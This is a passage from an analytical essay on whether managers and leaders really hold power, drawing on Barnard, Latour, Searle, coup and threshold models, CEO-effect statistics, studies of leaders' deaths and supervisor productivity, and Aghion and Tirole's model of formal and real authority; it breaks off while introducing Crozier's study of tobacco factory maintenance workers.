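Chester Barnard, an American telephone executive, brought a similar idea into the study of offices in *The Functions of the Executive* (1938). Barnard held that an order has authority only if the person who receives it accepts it. He thought people accept an order if they understand it, can carry it out, and believe that it fits both the organisation's purpose and their own interests as a whole. On the rival view, which *Authority Revisited* calls the formal theory, a manager's superior delegates authority to her, having received it from someone above him, and so on up to the owners, who get theirs from society through the institution of private property.

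Hardly anyone goes through these questions for every order. Managers-net explains that Barnard used the term "zone of indifference" for the range of orders that people carry out without consciously questioning the manager's authority. An engineer would probably spend a month on reliability without questioning the order, but would question an order to wash the manager's car. Incentives can widen the zone, though Barnard doubted that money alone would widen it much.

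The formal theory and Barnard's view seem compatible, because the formal theory is about who has the right to give an order and Barnard's is about whether the order will work. But his view risks becoming empty. On his account, an employee who obeys because she is afraid of losing her job has accepted the order, since keeping the job is in her interest. If "accepting" an order just means going along with it, his claim is only that orders work when people follow them.

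The zone of indifference is more informative, because it exists before the manager says anything and an observer can ask people about it. Barnard also noticed that colleagues help maintain it. Most members of an organisation have something to lose if people stop following its orders, so they put pressure on anyone who disobeys. An engineer who privately thinks little of her manager can't remove the manager's authority just by ceasing to respect it.

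In *The power of associations*, the French sociologist Bruno Latour (1986) described power's dependence on other people as a paradox. People who merely have power aren't making anything happen, and when they exercise it, others do the work. Latour's example was Amin Gemayel, then president of Lebanon, who officially had power over the country although very few people acted on his orders. Latour concluded that power results from what other people do and can't be the cause of it.

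He contrasted two models of how an order travels. In the "diffusion" model, the person at the top gives the order its force, and it keeps moving until it meets resistance. In the "translation" model, the order has no force of its own. Like a rugby ball, it stops unless someone picks it up, and each person who does so has his own reasons and may change it. When a manager orders work on reliability, her deputy might turn the order into a list of forty tasks, and an engineer might use the month to rewrite a component she has disliked for years.

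Latour's view differs somewhat from the claim that power rests on belief, because he thought material things do much to hold people together. Written records, for example, can link people for longer than any meeting can. *Vers une géographie des associations hétérogènes* (Tollis, 2012) opens with Latour's remark that society "is not what holds us together, it is what is held together".

A blog post called *A concept of power without potentia* (2013) accepts most of this but rejects the conclusion that we should stop talking about power. It compares power to electricity. The current in a wall socket depends on a stable grid, but while the grid works, the power is really there. Likewise, a master can give his servant orders with little effort, while the servant has to work to make each request and the master can dismiss it with a gesture. This difference in effort lasts as long as the arrangement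 behind it does. *What has become of critique* argues that Latour's approach is a poor way to study social structures and that a realist sociology could better examine where power is concentrated.

Latour seems right that "she has power over them" poorly explains why a particular engineer did a particular thing. But that doesn't mean nobody has power between orders. Sugar in a dry cupboard is soluble because it would dissolve if someone put it in water. Dahl's measure likewise depends on what would happen if a manager gave an order, so she can score high on it on a day when she gives none.

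### Banknotes and chief executives

The philosopher John Searle gave a detailed account of things that depend on belief and still have effects, in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995). Mount Everest would have snow on its summit even if there had never been any people. But a piece of paper is a ten-pound note, and a woman is a chief executive, only because people collectively accept that they are. Searle called these "institutional facts" and gave them a general form:

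X counts as Y in context C

Here X might be a piece of printed paper, Y money and C the United Kingdom. Because the paper counts as money, it can do things that its physical properties don't explain, such as settle a debt. Similarly, a person who counts as chief executive can sign contracts for the company and must account to its board for what she has done. Searle calls such rights and duties "deontic powers". People don't have to like the arrangement to accept it, since acceptance in his later book *Making the Social World* (2010) ranges from enthusiasm to grudgingly going along.

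Searle distinguished two senses of "subjective". Money is subjective in the sense that it wouldn't exist without minds, but whether a note is worth ten pounds isn't a matter of opinion. Someone who decides that money is a collective fantasy still can't buy bread without it. Similarly, a junior employee who decides that her chief executive is merely a woman in an office may still find that her pass stops working.

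If dependence on belief made something unreal, then prices, marriages and national borders would be unreal too. A sceptic could accept that, but she would then be using "unreal" for things that bankrupt people and send them to prison, and no one could tell from the word whether an order is likely to have an effect. Even if power rests on belief, it doesn't follow that power has no effect.

The chief executive still differs from MacIntyre's clergyman praying for rain, because belief can only produce effects through what people do. Suppose some villagers believe that a neighbour can blight their crops with a curse. She can't, and the crops grow as they would have anyway. But if the villagers bring her food every week to keep her friendly, she has real social power over them, even though their belief about the crops is false. Dahl's formula would give her a high score for that power.

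Calling power an illusion may appeal to people partly because the beliefs that support power can be false. A king may have no divine right, and a manager may have no special insight into her industry. Exposing the false belief can feel like exposing the power as well, but at most it gives a reason to expect that the power would end if people found out. They might still obey because they want their pay or expect everybody else to obey.

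Power is usually compared to money, but in some ways the comparison is poor. A ten-pound note will buy nearly anything that costs ten pounds, whereas an order works only within the recipient's zone of indifference. A thief can spend stolen money as easily as its owner could, but a new manager who takes over her predecessor's formal authority may find that the team won't listen to her as it did to him. Money also comes in units, so anyone can tell which of two people has more of it, but Dahl could not say whether he or the New Haven police had more power.

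The most important difference is in who benefits. A shopkeeper accepts a banknote because he expects to pass it on without a loss, so nearly everybody who accepts money gains by doing so. The subjects of a tyrant often lose by accepting his rule, and many would like it to end. Money therefore holds up fairly well when people learn that it rests on convention. Economics students keep spending banknotes after learning that the paper is almost worthless. Currencies do collapse, but rarely because of this discovery. If a tyrant's subjects and soldiers all found out at the same time that none of them would defend him, he might lose power within a day.

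### Joining the side that will win

The political scientist Naunihal Singh studied how governments fall this way in *Seizing Power* (2014), a book about military coups. He focused on Ghana, which had ten coup attempts between 1966 and 1983, and spent a year there interviewing people from both sides.

Scholars had usually explained coups in one of two ways. Some compared a coup to a battle, which the plotters win by striking in secret and seizing the places from which the government controls the country. Edward Luttwak's well-known handbook on coups supports this view. Others compared a coup to an election, in which soldiers and civilians side with the plotters if they are unhappy enough with the government, and the side with more support wins.

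Singh thinks a coup is a coordination game, a situation in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. Officers care most about being on the winning side, and less about which side that is, because they want to survive, keep their troops alive and avoid a needless fight with other soldiers.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that being on the winning side is worth 10 points to an officer, being on the losing side is worth 0, and backing the side he privately prefers is worth 2 more. Let p be his estimate of the coup's chance of success. If he prefers the government, he expects 10p points from joining the coup and 10(1 − p) + 2 from opposing it, so he joins only if p is above 0.6. If he prefers the plotters, he joins if p is above 0.4. When all the officers put the coup's chances at 70%, they all join, including those who prefer the government, and the coup succeeds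 as they expected. When they all put its chances at 30%, nobody joins and it fails, again as they expected.

Coup plotters often seize a radio station, and the explanations differ on what they should broadcast. If a coup is a battle, they should use the station to direct their own forces and disrupt the government's. If it is an election, they should explain why they would govern better. Singh found that they most often announce that they have already won or, if nobody would believe that yet, that they are bound to win.

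Such an announcement can work without convincing anybody. An officer who is sure it is false should still join if he expects other officers to believe it, or expects them to think that he believes it. The broadcast creates common knowledge, meaning that everyone has heard it, knows that everyone else has heard it, and so on. A rumour that reached every officer separately would do this less well, because none of them could be sure what the others had heard. Singh calls the process "making a fact". The officers side with whoever they expect to win, as Dahl's chameleon does, but unlike the chameleon, they also decide who wins.

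A meeting can have the same effect as a broadcast. If a few generals speak confidently in favour of a coup and then ask whether anyone objects, few people will want to be first. Everybody will infer from the silence that nobody will resist, even if most of them are against the coup. In 1978 nearly all of Ghana's senior officers wanted to remove the head of state, General Acheampong, but they couldn't confirm this with one another because a meeting without him would have looked suspicious. Then Acheampong sent one of the generals a letter criticising the military command. The general used it as a reason to call a series of meetings, the last of which ended in a bloodless coup in Acheampong's office.

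Jerry Rawlings, a junior Ghanaian officer, took power with fewer than a dozen armed men. The government had broadcast warnings about him and begged people not to cooperate, which showed every soldier that it was frightened. For a soldier who heard that something was happening but didn't know how many others had joined, the safest choice was to stand aside. Each soldier who did so made Rawlings look stronger. His success is hard to explain if coups are like battles. Someone who thinks they are like elections could reply that the soldiers who stood aside may have liked him.

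The Soviet coup of August 1991 had the opposite result. The plotters held nearly all the senior posts in the government, and they moved while the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, was on holiday. But they let Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, reach the Russian parliament building. He gave speeches there saying that right was on his side, while his allies spread rumours that the coup was falling apart. The plotters had more than enough troops around the building to take it, but they quarrelled, distrusted one another and put off the assault until they lost heart, and the coup was over in three days.

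This fits Singh's theory well, but it doesn't rule out the others. If a coup is a battle, the plotters' failure to capture an obvious target on the first morning could explain their defeat. Yeltsin had also won a popular election two months earlier. Each explanation probably describes part of what happens, since Yeltsin could not have spread doubt about the coup from a jail cell.

Interviews are also a problem, because a soldier who stood aside has a reason to say afterwards that the outcome looked inevitable. That sounds better than saying he was frightened or secretly sympathised with the plotters. The theory would be easier to test if it made more predictions in advance. It does suggest that plotters will still want radio and television stations in countries where most people get their news by phone, because when there are only a few stations, each listener can be fairly sure what the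 others are hearing.

### A hundred people and one change of mind

The sociologist Mark Granovetter's article *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) helps explain how power that rests on belief can last for years and then vanish in a day. His example was a riot, but his model applies equally well to people who might defy a ruler.

Imagine 100 people in a city square. Each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must already be defying the ruler before he will join in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 starts shouting on his own. The person with threshold 1 sees him and joins in, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are shouting.

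If the person whose threshold was 1 becomes slightly more cautious, and his threshold rises to 2, the person with threshold 0 still starts shouting, but nobody in the square will join a lone protester. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter remarked that newspapers would report a mob of radicals in the first square and a single troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

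In reverse, the example describes a sudden revolution. For years one man shouts in the square every day, and the ruler's power over the other 99 seems nearly complete. Then one of the two people with a threshold of 2 loses his job, and his threshold falls to 1. By the evening everybody is shouting. A survey of the city's opinions that week would have shown hardly any change. Dahl's formula would have given the ruler a high score the day before and zero the day after, and both scores would have been correct.

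To see where such a process stops, let F(n) be the number of people whose threshold is n or less. If n people are defying the ruler now, F(n) will be defying him at the next step, so the number settles where F(n) = n. In the original crowd, F(n) is n + 1 until everyone has joined, so the process can't stop earlier. In the cautious crowd, F(1) = 1, and the process stops at one person. But because F(2) = 3, the rest would follow if a second person joined by accident. A ruler who arrests the second protester may be doing so because he understands this.

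Power is more stable when thresholds are close together. Suppose they follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation, a measure of their spread, is 10, fewer than one person in 100 defies the ruler, and about 15 would have to act at once to set off the others. Granovetter showed that as the spread widens, the number of people who act rises slowly to about 6 at a standard deviation of 12.2, then jumps to nearly 100 when the spread is slightly wider.

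Nobody in the square can see these thresholds, partly because people hide their opinions. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). People publicly support what they think others support, so a policy can outlive its popularity. In a survey of white Americans that he cites, 18% favoured racial segregation, but 47% believed that most whites did. When people discover how many others have been pretending, public opinion can change quickly. Such changes are hard to predict because the ruler and his opponents both see the same false display of support.

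The threshold model leaves out a lot. It allows only two choices, but most people in a coup try to avoid taking sides, and with a third option the number of people choosing each may cycle indefinitely. The model also ignores degrees of support. It doesn't account for earlier turnout either, so thirty protesters have the same effect whether there were ten yesterday or sixty, although a growing crowd is surely more encouraging than a shrinking one.

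It also lets everyone see the total and give everyone else equal weight. Real people mostly respond to those around them, and who can talk to whom may matter as much as what they think. Acheampong was safe as long as his generals had no excuse to meet. Similarly, a manager who meets her six staff separately may hear the same complaint from each, while each believes that nobody else shares it.

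## Do managers change what organisations do?

If managers have no effect, a company should do equally well whoever runs it and carry on as before when that person is away. Researchers have tested this with company accounts, hospital records, the deaths of heads of state and teams in a laboratory. They disagree most about the chief executives of large companies.

### Dividing up the profits

A company's profits depend on much besides its chief executive. Some years are good for nearly everyone, some industries are more profitable than others, and some companies outdo their rivals for decades. In 1972 the sociologists Stanley Lieberson and James O'Connor published a study of large corporations that tried to allow for these differences. Analysts using their approach first estimate how much of the variation in results is associated with the year, the industry and the company, and then how much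 more is associated with who was in charge at the time. Researchers call that last share the "CEO effect".

Thomas (1988) argued that the 1972 study and its successors had consistently shown that individual leaders make a difference, and he added supporting results from large British retailers. He thought that many readers had misread the 1972 study as proof that leaders matter little because circumstances constrain them.

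The CEO effect is usually modest, so people can read the same figures as evidence that managers matter or that they don't. *Reaffirming the CEO effect is significant and much larger than chance* (Quigley and Graffin, 2017) cites a typical example, a study that attributed 3.6% of the variation in return on assets (a company's profit as a percentage of what it owns) to the year, 11.8% to the industry, 19.1% to the company and 13.4% to the chief executive. The chief executive's share is larger than the industry's, and hardly anyone doubts that a company's industry affects its profits.

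### What dice can do

Luck may still account for much of such figures. Suppose every company rolls a die each year to determine its profit in millions. The chief executives serve four years each and have no effect on the rolls. A single roll has a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of about 2.92. The average of four rolls has a quarter of that variance, about 0.73, because high and low rolls partly cancel out. Some executives will still average 5 and others 2. An analyst who credits each executive with the average profit for their term will conclude that executives account for 0.73 / 2.92, or a quarter, of the variation in profits. If each served eight years, the share would be about an eighth.

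Fitza (2014), in *The use of variance decomposition in the investigation of CEO effects*, ran a version of this test on about 1,400 large American companies from 1993 to 2012. He found a CEO effect of 17.7% of the variation in their returns on assets. He then replaced every return with a random number but kept the real dates on which executives came and went. This should have eliminated the CEO effect, but it still averaged 13.3% over 100 trials. Fitza subtracted 13.8%, the top of the range that chance produced, from the original 17.7% and concluded that only 3.9% of the variation was clearly due to chief executives.

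Quigley and Graffin built a similar sample, with 3,627 chief executives and 20,348 company-years, or about 5.6 years each. If the dice argument is right, random numbers should give a CEO effect of 1/5.6, or 18%. The random numbers did give about 18% when Quigley and Graffin attributed variation in returns to executives before anything else. When they attributed it to years, industries and companies first, as researchers usually do, the random numbers gave 11.0% and the actual returns gave 18.0%.

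However, they argued that subtracting one figure from the other was a mistake. A standard correction, the adjusted R-squared, removes what the same number of meaningless labels would be expected to explain. It reduced the CEO effect to zero for the random numbers but only to 13.0% for the real returns. They also used a multilevel model, which groups executives within companies and companies within industries. This gave a CEO effect of 0.1% for the random numbers and 21.8% for the real returns.

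Their figures show why the subtraction takes off too much. The random returns were all noise, and 82.0% of their variation remained unexplained, compared with 44.4% for the real returns. The real data therefore contained only about half as much noise that could be credited to executives. If chance contributes in proportion to that noise, it accounts for about 6 of the 18.0 points (11.0 × 44.4 / 82.0), which leaves about 12. Quigley and Graffin seem to be right on this point.

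But a company's luck can last for years, whereas each roll of a die is independent of the last. A new chief executive may benefit from a product that her predecessor developed, or suffer for his mistakes, as Mary Barra did when she took over General Motors and inherited its recall of faulty ignition switches. Quigley and Graffin admit that they haven't ruled out this kind of luck, but they expect it to cancel out over many executives, since it makes some look better than they are and others worse.

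This seems wrong, because the CEO effect measures how widely executives' results are spread. Luck can cancel out in the average, but lasting luck that is unrelated to skill adds to the spread, making executives look more different from one another than they are. In his reply, *How much do CEOs really matter?*, Fitza (2017) reported that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the CEO effect was almost indistinguishable from chance, whichever method he used.

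### Shuffling the terms of office

*Leadership or luck?* (Berry and Fowler 2021) allows for luck that carries over from year to year, without having to know how long it lasts. The method keeps the yearly results in place and shuffles the leaders' terms of office. Suppose Ann runs a company for two years and Bob for the third, and profits are 5, 5 and 9. The real terms fit these figures perfectly, since profits changed when the boss did. The only other order has Bob in the first year and Ann in the next two, which fits badly because Ann's years now include both a 5 and a 9.

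One company can't show whether leaders matter, since its profits might have jumped in the third year anyway. But if leaders make no difference, then over hundreds of companies, leaders' real terms should fit the profits no better than shuffled terms do, even when good and bad luck comes in long runs. Berry and Fowler shuffle the terms many times and count how often the shuffled terms fit better. If this rarely happens, leaders probably matter.

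Berry and Fowler's results for American mayors show how misleading the older method can be. It attributed 60.8% of the variation in employment growth to the real mayors and 60.6% to imaginary mayors created by shuffling the real mayors' terms.

They also studied the chief executives of nearly 600 large American companies from 1970 to 2015, using nine measures that included profits, debt, investment and advertising. For return on assets, the executives' real terms in office fitted the data slightly worse than randomly shuffled terms did on average. Only cash holdings showed an effect that was statistically significant at the usual threshold. That could easily be luck, since nine independent tests have a 37% chance of producing at least one false positive.

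The test should have found a large CEO effect if there was one. In simulations, it nearly always detected leader effects that accounted for 25% of the variation, and usually detected those that accounted for 15%. It assumes that leaders affect results only while they are in office, so an executive gets no credit for building a factory that becomes profitable after she retires. But delayed effects probably don't explain the difference, because when Quigley and Graffin credited executives with results from one year later, their estimate of the CEO effect rose only slightly, and with a delay of two or three years it fell substantially.

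The same test found clear effects in sport. Coaches accounted for 21% to 30% of the variation in teams' winning records in American football, baseball, basketball and ice hockey. Baseball managers affected runs allowed more than runs scored, perhaps because a manager has to decide when to replace a tiring pitcher, while most managers would choose much the same batting order.

Even in sport, it takes years to tell which leaders are good. Berry and Fowler simulated the history of professional American football as if coaches made no difference, and in 62% of the simulations at least one coach had a first season as good as the best real one. No real coach had a record that clearly beat chance until he had coached for five seasons. Bill Belichick's record over 17 seasons with the New England Patriots did beat chance, since only 5 of 10,000 simulated leagues produced one as good. Office managers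 are harder to judge, because few have results as clear as a football score or keep the same team for five years before they are judged.

The test measures only whether leaders differ from one another, so the results for chief executives don't show that leaders have no effect. If a town has five equally good bus drivers, journey times won't depend on who is driving, but nobody will get anywhere without a driver. Similarly, Berry and Fowler note that companies may choose their chief executives so carefully that most of them perform about equally well, in which case replacing one with a random person could still be a disaster. Where leaders do differ, as in sport, the evidence against the no-effect claim is stronger, because a change of leader couldn't change the results if nothing leaders did had any effect.

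### Deaths in office

A country often changes its leader because its economy is doing badly, which makes it hard to tell whether the new leader caused a recovery. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office from illness or accident, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. They found 57 usable cases among 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, and compared growth in the five years before and after each death.

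Growth changes a lot from one five-year period to the next, so they tested whether it changed more than usual when a leader died. Annual growth in these countries had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. If each year is independent, the change between two five-year averages has a variance of 2 × 6² / 5, or 14.4. Around the deaths, the variance was 31% higher, an increase of about 4.5. Two leaders contribute to each change, the one who died and their successor, so the variance in leader quality is half that, about 2.25, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.5. A leader one standard deviation better than another therefore adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth.

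China's economic growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% after he died. In Mozambique, it averaged −7.7% under Samora Machel, who nationalised all private land, and 2.4% after his death. Jones and Olken chose these cases because they were dramatic, and growth barely changed after many of the other deaths. Across all 57 deaths, the average change was almost exactly zero, so the results don't simply reflect the disruption of losing a leader. As a check, Jones and Olken pretended that each death had happened five or six years earlier, and the effect disappeared.

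Leaders mattered much more in autocracies, where a one standard deviation increase in leader quality raised growth by 2.1 percentage points a year, while the deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect. Berry and Fowler got a similar result by shuffling leaders' terms in data going back to 1876. They found that leaders accounted for about 24% of the variation in growth within countries, but saw little sign of any effect in countries that had always been democracies. They note that William Easterly and Steven Pennings instead found that leaders explained at least as much variation in democracies as in autocracies. Easterly and Pennings (2020) also estimated individual leaders' contributions to growth in *Leader Value Added*, but few were statistically significant, so it is hard to tell which leaders are good for growth.

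If the difference between autocracies and democracies is real, it could be because democratic institutions restrain leaders, or because voters choose similar leaders. Jones and Olken found the largest effects among autocrats who ruled without political parties or a legislature. That fits the first explanation better and suggests that what a leader can do depends heavily on who else can stop him, although dividing 57 deaths so finely leaves small groups.

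A leader can also have such effects without getting what they want. Mao presumably didn't intend China's economy to grow slowly, but his years in power count as evidence that leaders matter because growth changed after he died. MacIntyre could accept this, since he held that people in charge affect others but can't choose the effects. Berry and Fowler's results for American state governors are also close to his view. Governors affected their states' revenue, federal aid and property crime, but there was little sign that they affected income or employment, which most of them promise to improve. The pattern is less clear for chief executives, because the test found no effect on investment or advertising, which they also control fairly directly.

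### When the boss is in hospital

None of these studies shows what happens when nobody is doing the job. *Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) came closer by studying chief executives who went into hospital. It used records on 12,753 Danish firms from 1996 to 2012 and compared each firm with itself under the same chief executive, so the results can't be explained simply by better firms hiring better people. An early draft, *Evaluating the Impact of The Boss* (Bennedsen and colleagues, 2012), reported that firms underperformed while their chief executives were ill. The published study found significant effects on profitability and investment.

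Bennedsen and colleagues found that hospital stays by other senior managers had no similar effect on performance. This counts against the possibility that failing businesses make their chief executives ill, since trouble at a firm should affect its other senior managers too. In a companion study, they found that profitability, investment and sales growth fell after a chief executive died and after a death in his family, but not after a board member died. A firm's troubles are unlikely to cause a death in the chief executive's family, so this is good evidence that his attention matters.

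Bolinger, Brookman and Thistle found a compatible result in American companies, using the older method of dividing up variation. They studied 2,687 chief executives and 11,501 other top managers between 2004 and 2017. The other managers also had important effects, but smaller ones than the chief executives had. Lasting luck could make both effects look larger than they were.

The Danish results are hard to reconcile with the no-effect claim, but they don't show how chief executives affect their firms. INSEAD, the business school where Bennedsen taught, describes the firms as small and medium-sized. The head of a small firm may design its products or deal with its biggest customer himself. If sales fall while he is in hospital, the loss of his own work, some of it technical, may matter more than the loss of his instructions to staff. Staff may also be waiting for his signature. He then has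 real power to delay things, but a rule letting someone else sign might work just as well as having him there. The effects were larger in family-controlled firms, in growing firms and in industries that rely on skilled people, which is compatible with either explanation.

### Supervisors and their teams

A manager's effect is easier to measure at lower levels, where companies have many managers doing the same job. *The Value of Bosses* (Lazear, Shaw and Stanton, 2015) uses daily output figures for 23,878 workers and their 1,940 supervisors at a large service company between 2006 and 2010. All the workers did the same computer-based task. Replacing a supervisor from the bottom 10% with one from the top 10% raised a team's output by at least 11%, more than adding a worker to a nine-person team would have. Workers with better supervisors were also less likely to leave the company.

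Lazear and colleagues also estimate that the average boss is about 1.75 times as productive as the average worker. This estimate is less secure than the comparison between good and bad bosses. If every team has a supervisor, nobody can observe how much a team would produce without one, so the estimate depends on a further assumption.

Better supervisors might also have ended up with better teams. In *How do you identify a good manager?*, Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2026) ruled this out by randomly assigning managers to teams in a laboratory experiment. They gave each manager several teams in turn and measured everyone's individual skill beforehand. They define a good manager as someone whose teams consistently do better than their members' individual skills would predict. One strong result may be luck, but if four different teams all do better than predicted, the manager is the most likely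 reason.

In the 2024 version of the paper, Weidmann and colleagues estimated that a good manager has roughly twice as much impact on a team as a good worker. The best managers tended to be good at economic decision-making, while age, gender and ethnicity did not predict who managed well. LinkedIn records showed that people who did well in the laboratory were more likely to be promoted in their real jobs, so the experiment seems to have measured something employers also notice.

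Weidmann and colleagues also measured the skills of store managers at a large retailer. Stores whose managers scored one standard deviation higher had $4.1 million more in annual sales, or 25% more. The managers' skill probably didn't cause all of that difference. The retailer may have given its best managers its busiest stores, and this part of the study, unlike the laboratory part, did not assign anyone at random.

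A trial in Indian textile firms, published by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues in 2013, randomly varied management practices rather than the managers themselves. Consultants helped some plants adopt routine practices such as recording defects and tracking stock, while a control group got much less help. The practices raised productivity by 17% in the first year. This is strong evidence that management matters, but the same owners were in charge before the consultants came and hadn't used their authority to introduce these practices.

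### The person and the post

A manager can affect an organisation because she is good at the job, or because the job gives her power that anybody in it would have. The studies mostly measure the first of these:

| Study | What varied | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Berry and Fowler | who held the post | differences between the people who reach it |
| Jones and Olken | which leader ruled, with a death setting the date | differences between successive leaders |
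| Bennedsen and colleagues | whether the chief executive was at work | the person and the post together |
| Lazear and colleagues | which supervisor a worker had | differences between supervisors |
| Weidmann and colleagues | which manager a team got, at random | a manager's skill in a fixed post |
| The Indian textile trial | whether consultants helped a plant | management practices |

None of these studies isolated the effect of a manager's title, which would require varying the title while keeping the person the same. Researchers could take a group of experienced engineers, make half of them managers at random, and have all of them ask colleagues to do the same things. The difference between the two groups in how often colleagues complied would be Dahl's measure of power applied to the title alone.

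There is some indirect evidence that a leader's skill needs a post with a lot of authority to have a large effect. Miller, in *Swineherds and Hogs on Ice*, applied Berry and Fowler's test to the chief judges of American state supreme courts and found no evidence that a chief judge's leadership affected how often the judges agreed. Chief judges also sit as ordinary members of the court, and although some can choose who writes an opinion, they can't order a colleague to agree with it. Autocrats without a legislature are at the other extreme, and who the autocrat is seems to matter a great deal. The two cases fit the idea, but they differ in too many other ways to prove much.

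These results mean that a skilled AI system in a supervisor's role could probably raise a team's output, if its skills affected people the way a good supervisor's do. They don't show whether people would take orders from an AI system, because the managers in every study were human and already had the post.

### Who overestimates managers?

To test whether people overestimate managers' power, we need to compare how much power managers have with how much people think they have. *How much do leaders matter?*, from Harvard's D3, gives figures for both. In a study by Stanford's Rock Center for Corporate Governance, chief executives attributed 30% of their companies' performance to themselves, and directors attributed 40% to the chief executive. A 2010 estimate from research on CEO effects was 14% of profitability.

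The gap looks large, and it would be larger if lasting luck has inflated the 14%. But the figures may not measure the same thing. A CEO effect is the share of the differences in results that is attributed to chief executives, while a chief executive who claims 30% of the performance may mean that the company would have earned 30% less without him. If all chief executives were equally indispensable, the CEO effect would be zero, yet they could all be right to claim 30%. Directors gave a higher figure than the executives did, which suggests that vanity isn't the whole explanation.

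Leo Tolstoy thought that great leaders mattered little and that people used them to explain events after the fact. Jones and Olken mention a modern version from psychology, in which the powerful leader is a social myth that people accept because it meets their psychological needs. The organisational researchers James Meindl, Sanford Ehrlich and Janet Dukerich tested a more moderate version in their 1985 article "The Romance of Leadership". In their experiments, people who read about a company's results gave its leader more of the credit or blame when the results were extreme.

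The readers may still have been right, because unusually good or bad leaders may well produce unusual results. But luck produces them too, as the simulated football coaches show, and someone who sees only the results can't tell leadership from luck. Readers who responded mainly to how extreme the results were would therefore give lucky leaders too much credit and unlucky ones too much blame.

Americans also seem to give chief executives more credit than they used to. Quigley and Hambrick (2015) argue that this is at least partly justified, because the CEO effect has grown considerably over the decades. They measured it by dividing up variation, so Fitza's objection about lasting luck applies to their result too. The CEO effect could have grown without any change in what chief executives can do if luck has become more persistent, or if companies' fortunes have become more volatile in ways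 that happen to coincide with executives' terms.

Some evidence also suggests that having power makes people overestimate their control. In 2009 the psychologist Nathanael Fast and colleagues asked people to recall either having power over somebody or somebody having power over them. They then offered a reward for predicting the roll of a die, and let people choose whether to roll it themselves or have someone else do it. Everyone who had recalled having power chose to roll, but many of the others did not.

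It makes no difference who rolls a die, so the people who insisted on rolling it themselves seem to have felt an illusory sense of control. But their situation was quite different from a manager's. They lost nothing by choosing to roll, and they had only remembered having power. A manager, unlike someone rolling a die, gets some feedback when her staff ignore her, although she may get very little if they hide their disagreement.

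Weidmann and colleagues' experiment with laboratory teams comes closer to real management. They let some participants volunteer to manage and chose others by lottery. The volunteers did worse than the people chosen by lottery, partly because they were overconfident, especially about their social skills. Companies usually appoint managers from people who want the job, so they may be selecting people who overrate their social skills.

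## Who decides when title and knowledge are in different hands?

A manager who overrates her own influence still has the right to approve decisions, and people who know more than she does still need her approval. In Dahl's XYZ Corporation, the president announced every policy, but the head of sales had thought of each one first, and nobody disobeyed an order. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains that whether a superior ends up approving other people's choices depends on who knows more and how closely their goals match.

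### A superior who can't check everything

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior has the formal authority to choose a project, and a subordinate helps her look for one. At first, all the projects look alike to both of them. The superior investigates, and with probability E she learns what every project is worth. The subordinate also investigates, and he learns this with probability e. Some projects would be disastrous, so neither of them would pick one blindly. There are three possibilities:

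- If the superior is informed, she chooses her own favourite, whatever he proposes.
- If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his favourite and she approves it.
- If neither is informed, they do nothing.

Suppose E is 0.2 and e is 0.9. The superior decides in 20% of cases, although the organisation chart would show her in charge of all of them. The subordinate decides when he is informed and she isn't, which happens in 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of cases. In the other 0.8 × 0.1, or 8%, neither is informed and they do nothing.

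She approves his proposals because she expects them to be better for her than doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole use α for how much his favourite project is worth to her on average, as a fraction of what her own favourite is worth to her. In the simplest version, one project is good for her, one is good for him, and α is the chance that they are the same project. If α is 0.5, half of the proposals she approves bring her nothing. If his favourites usually did her serious harm, she would reject them all, and his knowledge would give him no authority.

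By Dahl's measure, M, the subordinate has a lot of power. The superior goes ahead with a project in 92% of cases with him and 20% without him, and M is the difference, 0.72. But he doesn't have power in Weber's sense, because he could not carry out his will against her resistance. She can overrule him, and he gets his way only because she has no good reason to overrule him.

### Why closer supervision can backfire

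The subordinate's knowledge makes a difference to him only when the superior is uninformed, since otherwise she picks her own favourite anyway. If his favourite is worth b to him, becoming informed is worth (1 − E)b on average. He therefore puts in effort until the cost of raising e a little further, written g′(e), equals that gain:

g′(e) = (1 − E)b

If she supervises more closely and E rises from 0.2 to 0.6, his gain falls from 0.8b to 0.4b. How much his effort falls depends on how the burden of extra effort, g′(e), changes with e. Suppose it is proportional to e, so that e also halves, from 0.9 to 0.45. Suppose too that her favourite project is worth 100 to her and the alternative is worth nothing.

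| | Light supervision (E = 0.2) | Close supervision (E = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Superior decides | 20% | 60% |
| Subordinate decides | 72% | 18% |
| They do nothing | 8% | 22% |
| Her average return if α = 0.5 | 56 | 69 |
| Her average return if α = 0.9 | 85 | 76 |

If they agree only half the time, close supervision brings her 13 more, which she has to weigh against the time it takes. If they agree 90% of the time, close supervision leaves her worse off even before counting her time.

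Aghion and Tirole's argument is about work in which somebody first has to find out what is worth doing. They contrast it with cases like embezzlement, where both sides know in advance what the subordinate must not do, and closer checks make him behave better.

A superior who wants her staff to show initiative therefore has to convince them that she won't interfere. She can give them the formal right to decide, or she can have too many subordinates to supervise properly. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm in their model should always overload its managers to some extent. If a manager only promised not to check her staff's work, they would have no reason to believe her, but they can see that an overloaded manager has no time to check it.

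Urgency has a similar effect. The sooner a product will be obsolete, the less time a superior will spend investigating before she approves it. A subordinate who favours a product she would dislike might therefore propose it late, although she may learn to be suspicious of late proposals.

How often a superior overrules her staff is a poor measure of the staff's real authority, because they may hold back proposals she would reject. Aghion and Tirole suggest, among other things, looking at whose favour people in the organisation seek.

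### The men who could repair the machines

The subordinate in the model knows which project is best. Some people instead have power because they can do something that others can't. The French sociologist Michel Crozier studied such people in several factories of the state tobacco monopoly, as *Michel Crozier's Long March* recounts. Each workshop had about a dozen maintenance workers, according to a teaching case from Université Paris-Saclay. They were highly skilled, and the monopoly recruited them through difficult trade tests.

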